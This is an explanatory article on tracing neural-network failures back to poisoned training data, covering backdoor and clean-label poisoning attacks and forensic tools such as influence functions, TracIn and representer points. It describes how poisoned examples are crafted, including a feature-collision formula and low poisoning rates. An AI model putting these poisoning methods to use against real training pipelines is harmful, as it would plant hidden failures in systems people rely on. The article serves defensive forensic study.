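# Tracing a neural network's failures to poisoned training data with gradients and influence estimates

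## What does it mean to trace a model's failure to poisoned training data?

Data poisoning means adding or altering examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. In traceback, an investigator starts from a bad output and works back to the training examples responsible for it. This work draws on both machine learning and computer forensics.

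Suppose a company builds a traffic-sign reader for cars and buys some of its training photographs from an outside vendor. The vendor secretly includes photographs of stop signs with a small yellow sticker, labeled "speed limit". The company trains a neural network on all the photographs, tests it on ordinary ones, finds nothing wrong and ships it. Months later, a car mistakes a stop sign with a yellow sticker for a speed-limit sign. The investigator has the car's photograph of the sign, the network's wrong answer, the trained network and the training data. The photograph and the wrong answer form a *failure event*, the starting point of every trace.

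The attack has worked in experiments. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) added doctored copies to a set of 8,612 images of US traffic signs and trained a detector on the result. When the sticker was a yellow square, the detector classified about 90% of doctored stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean images fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. They then photographed a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it note on it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The attacker in *BadNets* is a contractor who trains the network for the user. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) instead places the attacker in the data supply, as in the case above. Poisoned data can come from vendors, but *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also lists open datasets and web scraping as sources.

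### How training turns examples into parameters

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. For an image it returns a probability for each possible label. Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is on a single example, and that measure is the loss. A common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the example's label. If that probability is 90%, the loss is about 0.1; if it is 1%, the loss is 4.6. Training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss over all n examples as small as possible:

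θ* = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ L(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

Here xᵢ is an image and yᵢ its label. Solving this exactly is out of reach for a large network, so training goes by small steps. The gradient of an example's loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and it gives the direction and size of the parameter change that would most increase that loss. At each step the training program draws a small random batch of examples, averages their gradients, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

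θ(next) = θ(now) − η × (average gradient of the batch)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. After thousands of steps, the program stops and keeps the parameters it has reached.

Training does not check whether labels are true. A stop sign with a yellow square on it and the label "speed limit" yields a gradient like any other image, and one easy way for the network to reduce the loss on that image is to associate yellow squares with speed limits. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019) points out that, with the usual losses, misclassified inputs have more influence on each update, which attackers can exploit.

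### Kinds of poison

It matters to an investigator whether the attacker changed any labels and whether the failure appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Behaviour that depends on a trigger is called a backdoor.

The sticker case is a dirty-label backdoor, meaning that it uses a trigger and the poisoned images carry false labels. Those labels are a weakness because anyone who looks at the images can see that they are wrong. Tsipras and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to score a training set with 100 poisons among 50,000 images. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisons, while a random draw of 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

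A clean-label backdoor avoids that exposure. The attacker puts the trigger only on pictures of birds and leaves the label "bird" in place. If the pictures are otherwise unchanged, this fails, because the network can recognise the bird without the trigger and so learns little about the trigger. Even at a poisoning rate of 25%, the attack success rate, which is the share of attack inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wanted, passed 50% for only one class. Tsipras and colleagues therefore first distorted each picture slightly, so that a person could still see the bird but a network would find the trigger easier to learn. *Narcissus* (2022), a later attack of this type, needed to poison only 0.05% of the training set.

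Some poison needs no trigger at all. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, chose one test photograph, say of a fish, and aimed to have the network label it "dog". They started from a real dog picture b and searched for an image p that looks like b but that the network represents almost as it represents the fish t:

p = argmin over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

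The function f gives the activations in the network's next-to-last layer, and β controls how closely p must resemble the dog. A human labeller correctly labels p "dog". Retraining then shifts the boundary between the classes so that p falls on the dog side, and the unaltered fish image ends up there too. When only the last layer was retrained, a single poisoned image succeeded in all 1,099 trials, and overall accuracy fell by 0.2% on average. When every layer was trained, the attack took about 50 poisoned images and worked at most 60% of the time.

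Triggerless poison can also be dirty-label. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who corrupts labels in a lender's training data so that the model approves that one application. All these attacks act through training, unlike a false document in a database that a model searches only when it answers.

### What the failure event adds

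Most work on poisoning tries to stop it before it causes a failure. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) sorts the defences into methods that pick out corrupted examples, methods that flag a corrupted model after training, and training procedures that resist poison. All of them require guessing what an attack would look like, because the planted behaviour has not yet shown itself. Neural Cleanse, which scans trained models, tries to reconstruct the trigger on the assumption that it is small. A scanner has little to find in an attack like the one on the fish photograph. Such attacks "leave no footprint at the distribution level" (*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, 2025). Even a scanner that correctly flags a model does not identify the images that corrupted it.

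The investigator of the misread stop sign has an advantage over someone screening the data before training, because the photograph contains the trigger and the wrong answer is the one the attacker wanted. More usefully, the investigator can test any suspected set of training images by asking whether the network would still call this sign a speed limit if it had never seen them. But by then the damage has already happened. Prevention and traceback complement each other, and Shan and colleagues describe a case that no filter on the training data can cover, in which an attacker breaks into the server after the filter has run and before training starts.

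Tracing is narrower than cleaning the training data. It is meant to find the poison behind one observed failure, and may leave unrelated poison from a second attacker in the data. Failures can also have other causes. The network may have made an ordinary error, or someone may have altered the input to fool a sound model, which is called an evasion attack. The investigator has to rule out both before attributing the failure to poisoned data.

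### Two meanings of "responsible"

One meaning is counterfactual: take the examples away, train again, and the failure goes away. Write D for the training set, S for the suspected examples, x for the photograph and y for the wrong label. The effect of S is then

effect(S) = L(x, y; trained on D without S) − L(x, y; trained on D)

A positive value means that the network assigns a lower probability to the wrong answer when it is trained without S. When S is a single example, this value is the leave-one-out influence, the oldest measure in Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022). Removing any training data changes a model somewhat, so a fair test compares the result with removing the same number of examples at random. *TraceGuard* (2026) includes that comparison for three backdoor attacks. Removing the selected examples suppressed the attacks, but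 random removal did not suppress them to a comparable degree.

The other meaning of tracing is finding out who put the poisoned examples in the training data. Gradients can't show this, because two copies of the same image with the same label have identical gradients at any setting of the parameters, even if different vendors delivered them. Identifying the source requires a provenance record, a log of where each training example came from.

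An image's influence on a failure doesn't establish whether an attacker planted it. The network may have learned nothing from a planted image, and an honest photograph may happen to strengthen the wrong answer. In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) compared influence with origin, though in a setting without an attacker. They trained a model for tabular data on 5,000 synthetic tasks, each with a record of the mechanisms that had generated it, and ranked the tasks by estimated influence. Retraining without the top 5% lowered the model's mean score on real datasets by 0.013, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random removals lowered it by 0.002 on average, with a spread of 0.004 over four runs. The estimates had therefore found tasks that mattered, though only modestly. But they were poor at identifying the tasks' recorded origins, scoring between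 0.55 and 0.62 on the same kind of scale. "Origin" here means a generating mechanism rather than a person, but a high influence score would be no better as proof of who supplied an image.

### Why retraining cannot settle the matter

One could apply the counterfactual definition directly by training the network once on all the data and once more without each example in turn, then checking which omission removes the failure. For n examples, that takes n + 1 trainings. With 50,000 images and an hour per training, one machine would need almost six years. The results would also be noisy, because training starts from random values and takes the data in random order, so two runs on identical data give somewhat different networks. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this noise slowly. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, halving the error in the estimate of one example's effect takes about four times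 as many trainings.

Retraining without one example at a time would fail even with unlimited time, because poisoned examples work as a group. If the vendor planted 50 stickered signs and the investigator removes one, the other 49 keep the sticker working, so each poisoned example looks nearly harmless by itself. The investigator would have to test sets of examples, and a collection of n examples has 2ⁿ subsets. For 50,000 images, that number has more than 15,000 digits. Even if the investigator knew that exactly 50 images were poisoned, there would be about 10¹⁷⁰ candidate sets. Practical methods therefore estimate what retraining would show, mostly from gradients, and the first traceback system, by Shan and colleagues, discards innocent data one cluster at a time.

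Investigators of ordinary break-ins usually start with far fewer possible causes than those tracing a model's failure to its training data. An operating system can log which program read which file and which address it contacted. *SoK*, a survey of such auditing by Inam, Chen and colleagues, describes how software turns these entries into a dependency graph, which investigators can use to trace a malicious file to the mail program that saved it, and from there to a message. The approach struggles with long-running programs because each output may depend on every earlier input. Lee, Zhang and Xu call this problem dependence explosion in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, and they address it by splitting the run into separate units of work.

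Training doesn't keep the effects of individual examples separate. Each example's gradient has an entry for every parameter, and every later gradient depends on the parameters that earlier examples changed. A perfect log of the sticker network's training would therefore list all 50,000 images as possible causes of the misread sign.

### Counting hits and false accusations

Most tracing methods give each training example a score, and the investigator flags the examples with the highest scores. Suppose 50 of 50,000 images are poison, roughly the proportion in the harder experiment of Shafahi and colleagues. Plain accuracy is useless here, since a method that flags nothing at all is right about 99.9% of the images. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poison, and recall is the share of the poison that the method flags. An invented ranking shows how they trade off:

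| Images flagged | Poison among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 20% |
| 50 | 40 | 80% | 80% |
| 100 | 45 | 45% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 100% |

Plotting precision against recall for every possible cut-off gives a curve, and the area under it, the AUPRC, summarizes the ranking in one number. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a random ranking would score about 0.001, the share of poison in the data. Joining the four points above with straight lines, starting from full precision, gives about 0.83. When poison is this rare, measures that count errors as a share of the clean images can make a method look better than it is. In the last row, the method has flagged only 1.9% of the clean images, yet 95% of the images it flagged are clean.

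How much the false alarms matter depends on how the flags are used. A company that filters its data before training can accept the false alarms in the last row, because discarding 950 usable photographs removes less than 2% of its stock. They matter more when the flags are used to accuse a vendor. Suppose an honest vendor supplied 10,000 of the images, a guilty one supplied 1,000, including all 50 poisons, and the false alarms fall evenly over the clean images. With 1,000 images flagged, about 190 come from the honest vendor and 68 from the guilty one, so anyone who only counted flags would sue the wrong company. With 50 flagged, about 2 come from the honest vendor and 40 from the guilty one.

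Low recall is a problem too, because it can let an accomplice escape and leave enough poison in the training data for the attack to keep working. An attack that uses as little poison as *Narcissus* would need only 25 images in 50,000. Shan and colleagues want both precision and recall to be high, but they put precision first because false positives can lead to false accusations. They also warn of false flags, in which an attacker crafts a failure event that makes the trace point to an innocent supplier. They want a trustworthy provenance record and a person to confirm the finding before anyone acts on a trace.

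## How does a gradient estimate what one training example did?

An influence function estimates leave-one-out influence from the trained network, without retraining it. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly to measure how much single data points affected a linear model fitted to a small dataset. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to modern machine learning.

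### From a change in weight to a score

R(θ) is the average training loss, L_z(θ) is the loss on one training example z, and F(θ) is the loss on the failure event. To compute F, the investigator labels the input with the network's wrong answer. For the misread stop sign, F is low when the network confidently answers "speed limit".

Training on all n examples gives θ*, the parameters at which R is smallest. Now let z count for slightly more than the others, by an amount ε. The best parameters become

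θ(ε) = argmin over θ of R(θ) + ε L_z(θ)

Every example has a weight of 1/n in R, so setting ε to −1/n removes z altogether. At a minimum the gradient is zero, which means that at the new optimum

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L_z(θ(ε)) = 0

Call the shift in the parameters Δ = θ(ε) − θ*. Over a short distance the gradient of R changes almost in proportion to Δ, and the matrix that gives the proportion is the Hessian H, which holds the second derivatives of R at θ*. Since ∇R(θ*) is zero, ∇R(θ(ε)) is approximately HΔ. The gradient of L_z hardly changes over the same distance, so its value at θ* will do. This leaves

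HΔ + ε ∇L_z(θ*) ≈ 0, and so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L_z(θ*)

With ε = −1/n, removing z shifts the parameters by about (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L_z(θ*). The last step is to multiply this shift by the gradient of the failure event, which turns it into a change in F:

score(z) = (1/n) ∇F(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L_z(θ*)

The raised T means that the formula multiplies ∇F(θ*) entry by entry with the vector to its right and adds up the products to get a single number, the dot product.

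A positive score means removing z would raise the loss on the observed output, so z pushed the model towards that output. A negative score means z pushed the model away from it. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the same convention. Koh and Liang instead report the effect of adding weight, so their sign is the opposite, and they leave out the factor 1/n. Papers also differ in which label they use for the test input. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, call an example harmful if more weight on it raises the test loss. A stickered stop sign is then harmful if the loss is computed for "stop" and helpful if it is computed for "speed limit".

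Without the Hessian, the score would only compare the directions of two gradients. When Koh and Liang left it out for a classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s, every training 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test 7 and every 1 to hinder it, although many of the 7s actually hindered it. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of how much the other examples resist a change in the parameters. One example can move the parameters a long way in a direction that barely raises the loss on the rest of the data. Few clean photographs of traffic signs contain a yellow square, so they should offer little resistance to the change that the stickered signs produce.

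The Hessian is also the hardest part to compute. ResNet-50, a common image network, has 25.5 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 650 trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid building the matrix by solving for one vector, H⁻¹∇F(θ*), with iterative methods that need only products of the Hessian with a vector. For a single training example, such a product takes about as long to compute as a gradient. The investigator computes the vector once per failure event, then takes its dot product with the gradient of each training example. For 50,000 images, this requires computing 50,000 gradients instead of retraining the network 50,000 times. Later methods such as EK-FAC and random projection further reduce the computation for language models.

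### Five numbers, one or two of them poison

In a simple example, the model is a single number θ and the loss on a training value y is ½(θ − y)². Training on the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 sets θ to their mean, so θ* = 2. Suppose the 6 is poison and the attacker wants the model to output 6. The failure loss is then F(θ) = ½(θ − 6)².

The gradient of the loss on y is θ − y, which at θ* is −4 for the 6 and +1 for each 1. The second derivative is 1 everywhere, so H = 1. Removing the 6 should shift the model by (1/5) × (−4) = −0.8. The failure event also has a gradient of −4, so the poison's score is (1/5) × (−4) × (−4) = +3.2. Each clean value scores (1/5) × (−4) × 1 = −0.8. Retraining on the four 1s gives a model of 1, so the actual shift is −1, and F rises from 8 to 12.5, an increase of 4.5. Both estimates are too small in magnitude, but they have the right sign, and the poison scores far higher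 than the clean values.

The five scores add up to zero, as they always do at an exact optimum, because the training gradients cancel there. So even a clean training set normally contains examples with positive scores for any given output, and only an unusually high score is a reason for suspicion.

If the attacker replaces one of the 1s with a second 6, the values become 1, 1, 1, 6 and 6, and the model equals 3.

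| Training values | Removed | Estimated shift | True shift | Estimated change in F | True change in F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | the 6 | −0.8 | −1 | +3.2 | +4.5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | one 1 | +0.2 | +0.25 | −0.8 | −0.97 |
| 1, 1, 1, 6, 6 | one 6 | −0.6 | −0.75 | +1.8 | +2.53 |
| 1, 1, 1, 6, 6 | both 6s, by adding the separate estimates | −1.2 | −2 | +3.6 | +8 |

The separate estimates for the two 6s sum to −1.2, but removing both moves the model by −2. Each 6 also scores 1.8, down from 3.2 when there was only one, because the model is now closer to it and its gradient is smaller. Adding a second poisoned example therefore makes the first appear less harmful, even though the two do more damage together.

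For a simple mean, the estimated shift equals the true shift multiplied by the share of the data that remains, here 80% with one value removed and 60% with two. By that rule, removing 50 poisons from 50,000 images would give an error of only 0.1%. The estimate is less accurate for a network because the curvature of its loss changes as the parameters move. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) tested the removal of many kinds of groups from real datasets. The estimated effects correlated well with the true ones even where they were far off in size, but the paper also showed that this correlation need not hold in general. If the correlation holds, the estimates can help an investigator choose between suspect groups, but they will not measure how much damage a group did.

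### What the derivation assumes

The derivation makes three assumptions. First, the average loss must be strictly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Second, training must have reached that point, because the derivation sets ∇R(θ*) to zero. Third, the change must be small enough for a linear approximation. Logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights, satisfies the first two assumptions if training includes a penalty on large weights and runs long enough.

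Deep networks usually violate both of those conditions. They have many minima, and engineers normally stop training before the network reaches any of them. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the Hessian at that stopping point is either singular, so it has no inverse, or indefinite, so the loss curves downwards in some directions, and that the formula is undefined. Whether a change is small depends on what the investigator removes. Removing a single image from 50,000 is usually a small change, but removing all the poison behind a working backdoor may not be, since it is supposed to change what the network does.

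The usual fix is damping, which replaces H with H + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number large enough to make every curvature positive. Damping also shrinks the estimates. In the five-number model, λ = 1 would halve them all. Many implementations also replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, which is computed as if the network's outputs were linear in its parameters and has no negative curvature under common losses. These changes make the calculation possible, but *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that it then estimates something other than the leave-one-out effect.

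### Are the estimates fragile?

Koh and Liang checked their estimates against retraining. With logistic regression on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones for the 500 most influential images. They then deliberately violated the method's assumptions by using a small convolutional network of 2,616 parameters that had not converged and whose Hessian needed damping. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86 for the 100 most influential images.

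They also ran an experiment that resembles a trace, again with logistic regression. A hospital dataset of about 20,000 diabetic patients included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, and the trained model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one such error, the four children left in the training data were the most influential patients, each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next. The three readmitted children had pushed the model towards the error and the fourth had pushed against it. The result is encouraging, but the model was convex and almost nothing else in the data resembled the three that contributed to the error.

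*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tested larger networks, including ResNet-50. It compared the estimated ranking of training examples with the ranking from retraining, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For a tiny network trained on flower measurements, whose Hessian can be computed exactly, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. On MNIST, with weight decay and the test image that had the highest loss, the correlation was 0.87 for the small convolutional network, 0.51 for LeNet (about 44,000 parameters) and 0.22 for ResNet-50.

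The pattern was less regular on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The correlation was 0.63 for VGG13, a 13-layer network, and 0.36 for ResNet-50, and weight decay made the estimates for VGG13 slightly worse. The correlation also varied widely between test images, from 0.38 to 0.92 even for the small network on MNIST. An investigator has to use the image on which the network failed, and cannot tell from the scores alone whether the correlation for that image is high.

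With ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, Basu and colleagues tried two test images, and the correlations were below 0.15 for both. But they also found that the benchmark was unreliable. When they trained the original model for two more passes over all the data, without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, a change that could easily hide the effect of a single photograph.

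*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. First, a network retrained from scratch can end up in a different minimum, whereas the formula describes only the neighbourhood of the existing parameters. Second, damping keeps the estimate closer to those parameters than retraining would. Third, if the network had not converged, retraining also includes the effect of extra training. The fourth and fifth parts are the errors of the linear approximation and the iterative solver. In most networks, these two were at least ten times smaller than the other three.

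So the calculation was fairly accurate, but for a different quantity, which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It gives the parameters that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θₛ) − ε L_z(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²

Here θₛ stands for the parameters when training stopped, optimal or not, and ε is now the weight taken away from z. Dᵢ, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the network's prediction on training example i has moved from its prediction at θₛ. The formula describes what happens if someone makes the existing network worse at z while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they were.

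Bae and colleagues deleted random MNIST training images one at a time and compared the estimated changes in test loss with three kinds of ground truth. The table gives the ordinary (Pearson) correlations.

| Network | Retraining from the original starting point | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
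| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The estimates agree strikingly well with the PBRF, but their rank correlation for LeNet was only 0.52, which matters because a tracer works with ranks. The poor agreement with retraining looks worse here than in the work of Basu and colleagues, partly because the deleted images differ. Basu and colleagues mostly retrained without the images that had the highest estimated influence. When they used images from the 30th percentile of the scores, their correlations fell sharply. Estimates seem more reliable at the top of a ranking, where an investigator looks first.

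Later work has largely accepted the reinterpretation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the PBRF as its target, and *Steering by Influence* treats the damped formula as the exact influence on the PBRF. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for finding influential or mislabeled examples. But it is no better than leave-one-out retraining at showing what a group of poisoned examples did together. Its first term covers all the training data, so if z is one of 50 stickered signs, the PBRF also holds the network's predictions on the other 49 in place. Confirming a trace still requires retraining without all the suspected examples at once.

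Sindlinger and colleagues tested directly whether high influence scores identify the training data responsible for what a model learned. They trained small language models on a text collection with and without the sentences that had a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact. When only the model trained on the full collection learned the property, they checked whether the sentences with the highest influence scores were the ones withheld from the other model. On average the highest-scoring sentences were relevant, but some did not contain the property, and in a search for poisoned data those would be false alarms.

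### TracIn follows the training run

Another approach avoids the Hessian and the need for an optimum by adding up what each example did while training was under way. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, call it TracIn. Suppose that step t of training uses only the example z, with learning rate η_t, and so shifts the parameters by −η_t ∇L_z(θ_t). If the step is small, the loss on the failure event falls by approximately the learning rate times the dot product of two gradients:

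F(θ_t) − F(θ_{t+1}) ≈ η_t ∇F(θ_t) · ∇L_z(θ_t)

When the two gradients point in similar directions, the step that reduces the loss on z also makes the observed output more likely. TracIn sums this product over every step that used z. A positive total again means that z pushed the model towards the output. Garima and colleagues call such an example a proponent, and they call an example with a negative total an opponent. If we could measure each step's change in loss exactly, the totals for all the examples would add up to the full drop in F between the start and end of training.

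Real training uses batches, and as Hammoudeh and Lowd point out, going through the data one example at a time would be far too slow. TracIn therefore divides the product by the batch size and credits each member of the batch with its own share. It would also need the parameters at every step, which nobody keeps. The practical version, TracInCP, uses the checkpoints that engineers save during training anyway:

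TracInCP(z) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L_z(θᵢ) · ∇F(θᵢ)

The sum is over the saved checkpoints, where θᵢ is the model's parameters at checkpoint i and ηᵢ is the learning rate around that time. The formula treats each example as if it were used in training exactly at the checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says this approximation may make the estimate less accurate.

The estimate depends on which checkpoints are used. Garima and colleagues recommend those from periods when the loss is falling steadily, because the loss fluctuates at the start and the gradients are tiny once training has converged. On MNIST, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one did. On CIFAR-10, where they had planted wrong labels, an early checkpoint turned up more mislabeled deer and frogs, and a later one turned up more mislabeled trucks.

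The five numbers show how TracIn differs from an influence function. The model starts at 0 and trains on all five values, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, in every step, with a learning rate of 0.5. It moves to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. Over these three steps the 6 scores 3.6 + 2.5 + 2.0, or about 8.1. Each 1 scores 0.6 in the first step, nothing in the second and −0.2 in the third, or about 0.4 in total. The influence function gave the clean values −0.8, but TracIn gives them positive scores because they pulled the model up from 0 in the first step, closer to 6. The model would still have ended up closer to 6 if one of them had been missing. A clean photograph can likewise get a positive TracIn score if the network learns something general from it early on.

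Garima and colleagues argue that near-copies of a training example affect its TracIn score less than they affect a leave-one-out measure. Poisoned examples that share a trigger are similar to near-copies. In the five-number model, adding a second 6 lowers the first one's TracIn score from 8.1 to 7.0, a proportionally much smaller drop than the influence score's fall from 3.2 to 1.8. This advantage fades if training continues long after the model has settled, because each further step adds the product of the same two final gradients.

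Garima and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label, then ranked all the images by self-influence, the score an example gets when it is also the test input. The first fifth of the TracInCP ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. Influence functions and representer points, a last-layer method, each found fewer than half in the first fifth of their rankings. All the scores used only the last layer, so the comparison was reasonably fair, but the experiment tested data cleaning and did not start from a failure. Clean-label poison would probably stand out less in such a ranking.

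### Representer points

Representer points explain an output by how closely the network's representation of the test input matches its representations of the training examples. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, start from a network whose training loss includes a penalty λ times the squared size of the last layer's weights. If training has reached a point where the gradient for that layer is zero, the penalty and the training examples balance exactly, and the last layer's weights are a weighted sum of the examples' activations. The scores that the network gives the classes, before it turns them into probabilities, then split into one contribution per training example:

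output(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ f(xᵢ) · f(x), where αᵢ = −(1/(2λn)) × ∂L/∂output at example i

As before, f gives the activations in the next-to-last layer. A training example contributes a lot to a class if the network represents it similarly to the test input and its weight αᵢ for that class is large. The weight is large when the network has not fully fitted the example's label. Positive contributions raise the class's score and negative ones lower it. In one case, a network misclassified an antelope as a deer. The strongest negative contributions came from pictures that contained antelopes but were labeled as another animal in the scene.

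The representer point method is fast, taking less than a minute to fit the last layer and compute the contributions for a 16-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. However, few networks already meet the zero-gradient condition, so the investigator has to fine-tune the last layer first, and Garima and colleagues warn that the resulting network may differ from the one that failed. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that the method also depends only on the final layer's representation, while influence functions use the whole model. If poisoned images taught the earlier layers to detect a yellow square, the method does not measure that effect.

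### The final parameters or the whole run

Influence functions and representer points need only the final parameters and the training data, so an investigator can use them even if the network's owner kept nothing else. TracInCP needs checkpoints saved during training. With only the final checkpoint, it reduces to a single dot product of gradients, which Garima and colleagues expect to be noisy.

A more exact way of using the run is unrolled differentiation, which computes how a slightly smaller weight on z would have changed every later step. If r is the effect on the parameters so far, each step updates it by

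r(next) = (I − η H_t) r(now) + (η/b) ∇L_z(θ_t)

where H_t is the Hessian for the current batch and b the batch size. The second term appears only when z is in the batch. It records the push that z would no longer give, much as TracIn does, while the first term follows what later training does to the pushes already missing, which TracIn ignores. With the five numbers, r for the poison settles at −0.8, exactly the influence function's estimate. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, show that the agreement is no accident. Under certain conditions, which do not include convexity, influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation if training runs long enough. This helps to explain why they work at all in deep networks. Unrolled differentiation tends to be more accurate in experiments, but it is also more expensive.

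Because training is random, Mlodozeniec and colleagues also question whether an example has one fixed effect to estimate. In a small regression task, they found an example whose removal barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary far more from one run to the next. A score based on the average would not reflect that added variation. An investigator who confirms a trace by retraining should therefore retrain several times both with and without the suspected examples.

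Gradients computed at the final parameters can also miss an effect that was clear earlier in training. With cross-entropy loss, the part of the gradient that comes from the label's own score is proportional to one minus the probability that the network gives the label. While the network is still learning the sticker, it may give "speed limit" a probability of 50% on a poisoned sign. By the end of training, that probability may be 99.9%, which makes this part of the gradient 500 times smaller. The effect is still visible at an early checkpoint, but a score computed at the end may rank the sign below ordinary photographs that are hard to classify. Renormalised scores are meant to correct this problem.

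## Why do plain influence scores miss poisoned examples, and what repairs them?

*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) shows that poisoned examples that a network has fully learned have tiny gradients, which can badly mislead a trace even in an easy case that any working method should solve.

The researchers mixed 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of frogs and airplanes with 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST, which they labeled "airplane" to act as a crude backdoor. They chose frogs and airplanes from the 45 possible pairs of CIFAR-10 classes because a network trained on only those photographs came closest to random guessing on handwritten digits, with an error rate of 47.5%. The photographs therefore barely bias the classification of a zero toward either class. Networks trained with the 150 zeros included classified every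 test zero as an airplane, so those 150 examples are clearly responsible.

Hammoudeh and Lowd trained 30 copies of ResNet9, a small image network, from different random starting points. For each copy, they traced a randomly chosen test image of a zero back to the training data. A random ranking of the training data would have an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of about 0.015. Influence functions scored 0.029, representer points 0.030, TracIn 0.140 and TracInCP 0.309. Influence functions ranked photographs of frogs highest, although frogs carry the opposite label.

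### The low-loss penalty

With two classes, the network can have a single output a, and the loss ℓ depends on the parameters only through a. The chain rule then splits an example's gradient into two factors:

∇L_z(θ) = (∂ℓ/∂a) × (∂a/∂θ)

An example's loss gradient is the product of two factors. The first, ∂ℓ/∂a, is how much the loss changes with the network's output a, and the second is how much the output changes with each parameter. For cross-entropy, the size of the first factor is 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the example's label. Suppose p is 0.9999 for a poisoned image of a zero and 0.6 for an ordinary photograph. The zero then has a loss of 0.0001 and a first factor of 0.0001, while the photograph has a loss of 0.51 and a first factor of 0.4. If their second factors are equally large, the photograph's gradient is 4,000 times larger. Influence functions, TracIn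 and TracInCP all multiply by this gradient, and representer points multiply by ∂ℓ/∂a itself, so all four methods shrink the zero's score. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty.

They also prove a theorem for models with one output and a loss function that is twice differentiable, strictly convex, and either always decreasing or symmetric around zero. Of any two examples, the one with the lower loss has the smaller first factor, because a strictly convex curve gets flatter as it descends. Two-class cross-entropy and squared error both meet these conditions. With more than two classes, the ordering usually holds, but there are exceptions.

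The theorem doesn't cover the second factor, so the length of the whole gradient has to be measured. In the frog and airplane networks, the median loss on the zeros was generally several orders of magnitude below the median loss on the photographs, and the ratio of their median gradient lengths followed the losses closely.

The zeros reach such a low loss because they resemble each other. Every training step on one zero also reduces the loss on the other 149, whereas a step on one photograph of a frog helps less with the others because the photographs vary more. More sophisticated poison tends to behave the same way. Hammoudeh and Lowd cite earlier work in which networks learned poisoned examples faster than clean ones and predicted their labels with unusually high confidence.

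The low scores are correct in one sense, because the other 149 zeros would compensate if any one were removed. But the scores are little help to an investigator who wants to find all 150.

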